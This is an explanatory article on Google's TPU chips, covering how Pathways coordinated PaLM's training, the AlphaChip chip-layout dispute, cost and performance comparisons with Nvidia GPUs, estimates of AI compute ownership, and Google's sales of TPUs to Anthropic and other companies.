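Central control is normally slow because instructions must cross the data-center network, which typically takes about ten times as long as sending them from a host to its own chips. Suppose a program has three steps, A, B and C, that run on different chips, and each step needs the results of the one before. In a simple design, B's host starts preparing only after A's host has issued its instructions, and C's host waits for B's in the same way. If the calculations are short, the chips sit idle while the hosts prepare the next steps.

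Pathways can avoid most of this waiting because the size of each result is usually known before the program runs. The hosts for A, B and C reserve memory and prepare their instructions at the same time, before any results exist. When A finishes, its chips send the results straight into the memory reserved for B, and B starts. If the size of a result depends on the data, Pathways prepares the steps one at a time instead.

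The system also has to make the chips run shared calculations in the same order. A TPU runs one calculation at a time and cannot interrupt it, so if two chips started two shared calculations in opposite orders, each would wait for the other forever. A central scheduler in each group of connected chips prevents this by setting one order for all of them.

To measure how much central control slowed Pathways, Barham and colleagues repeatedly ran a small calculation, lengthening it until Pathways was as fast as JAX. Each calculation had to last at least 2.3 milliseconds on 128 TPUs and 35 milliseconds on 2,048 TPUs with 512 hosts. JAX was much faster when a program issued tiny operations one by one, but real training steps are long enough to hide the difference. Four Transformer models with 270 million to 11 billion weights trained at exactly the same speed on both systems.

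A test closer to PaLM's setup used a language model with 136 billion weights on two groups of 1,024 TPU cores, joined only by the data-center network. Although the groups had to exchange 1,030 gigabytes of data, they reached about 97% of the speed of a single group twice the size.

### The PaLM run

PaLM has 540 billion parameters. Narang and Chowdhery (2022) report in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* that Google trained it on 6,144 chips in two TPU v4 pods, then the largest TPU system used for training. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, had used up to 4,096 TPU v3 chips.

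Each pod contributed 3,072 of its 4,096 chips, or 48 of its 64 cubes, leaving the rest as spares. Without spares, a slice would have had to stop whenever something broke until technicians repaired it. At the average failure rate that Zu and colleagues measured, the run's 1,536 hosts would have had about 60 failures in 50 days.

Training used data parallelism between the two pods, so they only had to exchange their changes to the weights. This kept traffic between the pods low, which mattered because a pod's internal network has 50 to 100 times the bandwidth of the data-center network. Inside each pod, the chips used both data and model parallelism.

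The combined peak speed was

6,144 chips × 275 trillion operations per second = 1.69 exaFLOP/s

Jouppi and colleagues report that PaLM's training sustained 57.8% of the hardware's peak speed over 50 days, or about 0.98 exaFLOP/s. One exaFLOP/s is 10^18 floating-point operations per second.

This figure is the hardware utilization, which counts every operation the chips perform, including repeated calculations. To save memory, the chips discard some of the intermediate results needed for the backward pass and recalculate them later, which does not train the model any faster.

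Model utilization excludes the repeated work. Google's *Benchmarking FLOPs utilization on TPU v4* reports that PaLM achieved 46% by this stricter measure, which is about 0.78 exaFLOP/s. About a fifth of the operations were therefore recalculation. Model utilization is the better guide to training speed, because a program could raise its hardware utilization by repeating more work.

Even 46% was high for the time. By the same measure, Gopher reached 32%, Megatron-Turing NLG 30%, and GPT-3 21%. Megatron-Turing NLG had 535 billion weights and was trained on Nvidia GPUs. But PaLM's design made it easier to run efficiently. In a standard Transformer, each block runs an attention layer, which relates the words in a text to one another, and then passes the result to a feedforward layer, which processes each word separately. PaLM runs the two layers in parallel, which gave the compiler more ways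 to speed up the program.

Google also tested standard GPT-style models on 64 to 2,048 TPU v4 chips and measured model utilization of 44–56%. These were short benchmark runs on artificial text, but they suggest that PaLM's high utilization did not depend on its unusual layers.

### How much the designers foresaw

A large language model like PaLM was an excellent match for TPU v4, although Google had started designing the machine two years before the GPT-3 paper appeared in 2020. Jouppi and colleagues call its size and its optical switches "prescient". Their records of how Google used its TPUs show how much changed in the meantime:

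| Type of network | TPU v1, July 2016 (inference) | TPU v3, April 2019 (training and inference) | TPU v4 Lite, February 2020 (inference) | TPU v4, October 2022 (training) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLPs and recommendation models | 61% | 27% | 25% | 24% |
| Recurrent networks, such as LSTMs | 29% | 21% | 29% | 2% |
| Convolutional networks | 5% | 24% | 18% | 12% |
| Transformers | – | 21% | 28% | 57% |

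Large language models made up 31% of TPU v4 training in October 2022. A Transformer processes all the words of its input at once, while a recurrent network processes them one at a time, so Transformers can use many more multipliers in parallel and learn from much larger data sets.

The columns are not fully comparable because some cover inference and others training. Recurrent networks still made up 29% of inference on TPU v4 Lite, the inference version of the chip, in early 2020, so the drop to 2% may partly reflect the difference between inference and training. The 31% for language models is weak evidence that the designers had predicted demand. Google lacked the TPU v3 capacity to train large language models in a reasonable time, so researchers could hardly have used them heavily before TPU v4 existed.

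The designers predicted that models would need far more chips. Each generation of pod had four times as many chips as the last, and they planned for the failures that would come with this growth. They also knew about Transformers, which Google researchers had introduced in 2017. But the features that later helped language models were developed for other purposes. The designers added the switches for scale and reliability, and the three-dimensional network also helped recommendation models. Barham and colleagues built Pathways largely for future models that would run different calculations on different chips, whereas PaLM was a conventional model trained across two pods using Pathways.

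Jouppi and colleagues credit a flexible, general and balanced design. They point out that special hardware for recurrent networks would have been little use once those networks lost popularity. The chip's new 128-megabyte on-chip memory is a good example of the general design they favor. It helped one recurrent network most, doubling its speed, but it stayed useful as such networks declined because any program could use it. On average, it made Google's main programs about 1.2 times as fast.

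### Using machine learning to lay out chips

Google Brain also used machine learning to help design later TPUs. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021), in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, presented a program that learns by trial and error where to place a chip's large blocks. They reported that it did in under six hours what took engineers months. Google DeepMind, in *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* (2024), named the program AlphaChip and released a pre-trained version. Markov (2023), in *The False Dawn*, argued that it performed worse than human designers, commercial software and simulated annealing, an older method that makes random changes and tends to keep the good ones. He relied partly on a 2023 conference paper in which Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues tested the method. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*,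 replied that this test had skipped pre-training, used a twentieth as many processes to gather experience and stopped training too soon. They added that Google had used 10 AlphaChip layouts in TPU v5e, 15 in v5p and 25 in Trillium. Cheng and colleagues later repeated the test in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, using Google's pre-trained version, more computing power and newer chip designs. On a design that Google had published, simulated annealing scored 0.750 after 11 hours without a GPU, and AlphaChip scored 0.761 after 55 hours with eight GPUs, where lower scores are better. The TPU team's growing use of the layouts is some evidence that AlphaChip works well, but outsiders cannot check those designs, and on the ones they can check, older methods usually do at least as well with less computing.

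## How much of an advantage TPUs gave Google

TPUs could have helped Google in four ways. Each chip could be faster or use less power than a GPU, computing could cost less, Google could have more computing power, and its researchers could build better models or build them sooner. The evidence for lower cost is fairly good, and Google clearly owns more AI computing power than any other company. Evidence that TPUs led to better or earlier models is much harder to find.

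### TPU v4 against the A100

Jouppi and colleagues compared TPU v4 with Nvidia's A100 GPU, using results both companies had submitted to the MLPerf benchmarks. Both chips entered service in 2020 and use a 7-nanometer process. On BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, 4,096 TPUs were 1.15 times as fast as the same number of A100s. On ResNet, 4,096 TPUs were 1.67 times as fast as 4,216 A100s.

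The TPU outperformed the A100 even though the A100's peak speed is 13% higher. This is partly because the A100 cannot sustain its peak, which assumes a clock speed of 1,410 megahertz. On BERT, it averaged 1,280 megahertz because Nvidia's software limits the chip's power draw.

The A100 also used more power. On 64-chip systems, it drew 380 watts per chip on BERT and 273 on ResNet, compared with 197 and 206 for TPU v4, or 1.9 and 1.3 times as much. Multiplying these ratios by the speed ratios suggests that TPU v4 did about 2.2 times as much work per unit of energy on both benchmarks, though the speeds were measured on much larger systems than the power.

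Jouppi and colleagues could not fully explain the difference in power between TPU v4 and the A100, but the systolic array probably accounts for some of it. TPU v4's 128 × 128 arrays use each input 128 times, while the A100's 4 × 4 units use it only four times and so read on-chip memory more often. TPU v4 also has four times as much on-chip memory, so it reads main memory less often.

The researchers, who all worked at Google, did not test Nvidia's H100, which was announced in 2022, a year before their paper came out. They say that none of the three big clouds offered the H100 when they did the research, or even when they submitted the final version in 2023. They also say that the right chip to compare with the H100 would be the successor to TPU v4, made with similar technology. Google had defended its choice of the K80 in much the same way. Leaving out the H100 was fair for judging how well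 the engineers did in 2020, but it made the comparison of little help to anyone choosing a chip in 2023.

### Later TPUs against later GPUs

Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025), in *TPUv7*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, compare later generations of TPUs with Nvidia's chips. TPU v4 and v5 had much lower peak speeds than Nvidia's best chips of the time. Trillium, the sixth generation, came close to the H100's peak speed, but it arrived two years later and had two stacks of high-bandwidth memory instead of five. Ironwood, the seventh, is only about 10% behind Nvidia's GB200 in peak speed and memory bandwidth, and became generally available about a year later.

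Trillium also went back from 128 × 128 arrays to 256 × 256, reversing the TPU v2 team's move to smaller ones. Patel and colleagues credit the larger arrays with giving Trillium twice the peak speed of TPU v5p on a similar area of silicon. They describe Trillium and Ironwood as the first TPUs that Google designed after large language models took off. Until 2023, Google's main AI workload was recommendation models, which do less arithmetic for each byte they read.

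Advertised peak speeds also overstate how fast GPUs run. In tests designed to keep the multipliers as busy as possible, Nvidia's Hopper chips, such as the H100, reached about 80% of their advertised peak, and its Blackwell chips, such as those in the GB200, reached 70% to 80%. Patel and colleagues argue that Google had less reason to inflate its figures because it mostly used TPUs itself. That reason is weakening now that Google sells them.

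The eighth generation has separate chips for training (TPU 8t) and inference (TPU 8i). Broadcom, which helps Google design TPUs, began production shipments of the 8i in mid-2026. According to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, described the chip as comparable to, if not better than, Nvidia's new Vera Rubin GPU. This is a sales claim rather than a measurement, since Broadcom profits from every TPU it ships.

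### What Google saves by avoiding Nvidia's margin

A company that buys from Nvidia pays Nvidia's profit as well as the cost of making the hardware. The effect can be large, because

price = cost of making it ÷ (1 − gross margin)

If a chip costs $10,000 to make, a seller with a 75% margin charges $40,000 and a seller with a 50% margin charges $20,000. Google still pays a margin to Broadcom, but Patel and colleagues say it is much smaller than Nvidia's. Nvidia also earns its margin on the processors, switches, memory and cables that come with its GPUs.

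They estimate that an Ironwood chip costs Google about 44% less to own and run than a GB200. Ironwood has 90% of the GB200's peak speed, so Google gets 0.90 ÷ 0.56 = 1.6 times as much peak computing per dollar. In 2013 the engineers aimed for ten times the performance of GPUs at the same cost, but the GPUs of that time were not designed mainly for neural networks.

The cost estimate has no published error range and depends on prices that the companies keep confidential. Patel and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that Nvidia GPUs run at 30% of their peak in training. At that level, Ironwood would be cheaper per useful operation as long as it reached about 19% of its peak. Google measured 44–56% on TPU v4, so even if the cost estimate were fairly far off, TPUs would still be cheaper for programmers who know how to use them.

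Nvidia could lower its prices in response, and to some extent it already has. Patel and colleagues calculate that OpenAI saved about 30% on its Nvidia chips before deploying a single TPU, because Nvidia preferred investing in a large customer to losing it. Part of Google's saving therefore depends on Nvidia keeping its margins high.

Unlike a GPU buyer, Google also has to pay engineers to design each new chip and maintain the compiler, whether or not the chip turns out well. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains the group's estimates of AI chip ownership, puts Google's spending on TPU chips at $12–13 billion in 2025, based on Broadcom's disclosures. Broadcom has agreed to design and supply future TPUs through 2031, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity*.

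Google still faces chip shortages even though it designs its own chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures both TPUs and Nvidia's best GPUs, and both need high-bandwidth memory, so Google competes with Nvidia for the same factories. Epoch AI estimates that Google accounted for about 9% of Nvidia's data-center revenue in 2025. One reason is that many cloud customers want GPUs, but Epoch AI also cites an industry analyst who said that Google had to buy them because it could not get enough TPUs. Patel and colleagues consider electricity the main bottleneck, made worse by contracts with data-center owners that can take Google three years to sign.

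### A quarter of the world's AI compute

By 2023 Google had deployed dozens of TPU v4 pods, including eight for cloud customers, and was running over 90% of its training on TPUs. Two dozen pods would hold about 98,000 chips, 16 times as many as Google used to train PaLM.

The fleet has since grown much larger. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 Google owned the equivalent of about five million H100s, roughly 25% of the world's AI computing power. TPUs made up almost four million of these, with a confidence interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million. One H100-equivalent is the peak speed of an H100 on 8-bit numbers, so an Ironwood chip counts as about 2.3. Epoch AI notes that this conversion ignores differences in memory and software, and is most accurate for training.

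Owning the chips is different from using them to build frontier models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites Google's statement that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to Google Cloud. This half includes outside customers as well as businesses that use Gemini, Google's main family of AI models. The rest also has to run recommendation models and other products. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much the leading labs were using for research, training and inference in December 2025:

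| Lab | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The interval for Google DeepMind's compute is wide because outsiders do not know how Google divides its chips. DeepMind may have had more compute than OpenAI or considerably less. But OpenAI had to rent nearly all of its compute, while Google could move chips in its own fleet from other uses to DeepMind if it was willing to give up the revenue.

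Even Google can run short of computing power. By September 2026, the company was among the customers renting it from SpaceX, which had bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI.

### Did the chips produce better models, or earlier ones?

OpenAI used Nvidia GPUs for both GPT-3, released in 2020, and ChatGPT, released in November 2022. Google was not short of hardware in 2022. In April it announced PaLM, which had three times as many weights as GPT-3, and it also had LaMDA, a model designed for conversation that it had not released widely. Google lacked a public chatbot, and releasing one depended more on decisions about products and risk than on chips.

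TPUs have since proved good enough to train frontier models. Patel and colleagues report that Google trained every version of Gemini up to Gemini 3 entirely on TPUs. They ranked Gemini 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which ran mostly on TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, as the two best models in the world in November 2025.

A year later, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were the top two models on Epoch AI's capabilities index. Anthropic rents TPUs but also uses chips from Amazon and Nvidia, and OpenAI has relied mainly on Nvidia. A lab can therefore reach the frontier without TPUs, and Google's large supply of them did not keep it in first place.

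One explanation is that algorithms have mattered more than the size of training runs. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations.

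That is a small job for a modern fleet. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilization, 100,000 of them would finish 10^26 operations in

10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days

This would take up about a twelfth of the compute that Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. The final training run would not have required an even larger fleet.

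Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a lab with twice as much training compute as its rival is ahead by log 2 ÷ log 6 = 0.39 years, or less than five months of algorithmic progress. Google's estimated 1.6-fold advantage in computing per dollar amounts to about three months. A rival with slightly better methods could easily make up that difference.

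This calculation probably understates the value of compute, because researchers also need compute to find better algorithms. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Anthropic's spending supports this. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers. Cheap chips let a lab run more experiments, but the lab still has to choose useful ones.

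Google built the TPU for inference, where the saving matters more directly. Lower costs let the company offer AI in free products such as search, whether or not its model is the best.

### Nvidia's software lead and TorchTPU

Google had trouble turning its TPUs into a product because most outside developers write software for Nvidia's chips. They use CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming GPUs, usually through PyTorch, a framework that Meta created in 2016. *Google unveils TorchTPU in a push to break Nvidia's stranglehold* (Wheatley, 2026) cites estimates that developers use PyTorch for more than 85% of AI applications. Meta built PyTorch around Nvidia's chips because most researchers already had them.

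Google's researchers, by contrast, worked in Google's own frameworks, such as JAX. This put Nvidia's Volta GPU at a disadvantage when Google compared it with TPU v3 on Google's programs. Researchers elsewhere were less familiar with TPUs, and Google kept its best TPU tools inside the company. Patel and colleagues think the weaker public software mainly hurt small customers, since a lab like Anthropic could hire former Google engineers and write its own low-level code.

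In October 2026 Google released TorchTPU, an open-source version of PyTorch for TPUs. Google says developers can move an existing program to TPUs by changing a few settings instead of rewriting it. Amazon announced a similar tool, TorchNeuron, for its Trainium chips the same week.

TorchTPU already has a demanding user in Meta. Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers* reports that Meta now serves AI models in production on TPUs, using a new version of SGLang, a popular inference program, that works directly with PyTorch. Earlier versions needed JAX to run on TPUs. Meta's engineers know PyTorch better than almost anyone, so their success does not show that an ordinary company would find the move to TPUs easy.

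### Selling TPUs to competitors

Google has rented out TPUs since 2018, but in 2025 it began selling complete systems for use in other companies' data centers. Anthropic, the largest known customer, agreed in October 2025 to take up to one million TPUs. Patel and colleagues estimate that Anthropic would buy 400,000 Ironwood chips for about $10 billion and rent 600,000 from Google Cloud for $42 billion. In December, Tan confirmed that Anthropic had placed the $10 billion order (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

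Anthropic (2026) announced in April that it would get "multiple gigawatts" more TPU capacity starting in 2027. Broadcom put the amount at about 3.5 gigawatts in a securities filing that month, but its chief executive, Hock Tan, spoke of five in June, according to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*.

The prospectus that Anthropic published in October 2026 for its share offering gives a better idea of the scale. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter, counts about $400 billion of spending linked to TPUs:

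- $161.2 billion in five-year leases of TPU systems through Broadcom
- $114.5 billion with Google Cloud, an unknown part of it for TPUs
- $125–150 billion that Anthropic estimates it could spend on TPU computing from 2028 to 2031

Only the leases are clearly both binding and for TPUs. Sean (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that an amended filing put Anthropic's minimum payments to Google at $121.3 billion. Anthropic owes this amount whether or not it uses the capacity.

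In the same month, Oracle announced that it would rent out TPU 8t and 8i from 2027. It would be the first large cloud company besides Google to do so. The Information reported that month that OpenAI planned to buy TPUs, and OpenAI advertised for an engineer to adapt its models to them. The terms are unknown, and this plan is less certain than the others. OpenAI had rented some TPUs in 2025 and then said it had no plans to use them more widely.

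Google takes on some of its customers' financial risk to make these sales. A data-center lease usually lasts 15 years or more, while the chips inside are useful for four or five, so landlords worry that a young company will stop paying. Google promises to cover the rent if that happens. *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent* (Dina, 2026) reports that these guarantees grew from $6.5 billion in September 2025 to as much as $44 billion in July 2026.

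Google and Broadcom also help finance Anthropic. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) lists up to $42 billion from Broadcom and $20 billion from Google. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) adds that Broadcom's notes cover Anthropic's chip rent, and that the interest accumulates instead of being paid in cash. Some of the demand for TPUs therefore depends on money from their suppliers. The Broadcom leases average $32 billion a year, and Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $11.6 billion, an annual rate of $46 billion. If Anthropic's growth stalled, Google could lose a customer and have to pay rent on its data centers at the same time.

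The case for selling TPUs is that outside customers help pay for the next chips. Designing a new TPU costs about the same whether Google makes one million or five million, so each sale lowers the design cost per chip. Google Cloud's revenue rose 103% to $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its operating income tripled to $11.1 billion. Alphabet, Google's parent company, called TPU systems a meaningful contributor to the growth. Alphabet needs the income, since it spent $51.4 billion on capital projects that quarter. Google also owns part of Anthropic, so it benefits when Anthropic does well.

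The case against selling TPUs is that it gives Google's strongest competitors the same hardware. While TPUs are scarce, every chip that goes to Anthropic is one that Google DeepMind cannot use. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to two million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, half the computing power of Google's entire TPU fleet at the end of 2025.

If Google had refused to sell to Anthropic, it would have slowed Anthropic down, but probably not for long. Anthropic has committed $110 billion to Amazon and agreed to rent up to $120.5 billion of Nvidia-based computing from SpaceX, and its software can move work between different kinds of chips. Anthropic also warns investors that its suppliers are its competitors and could "prioritize their own compute needs."
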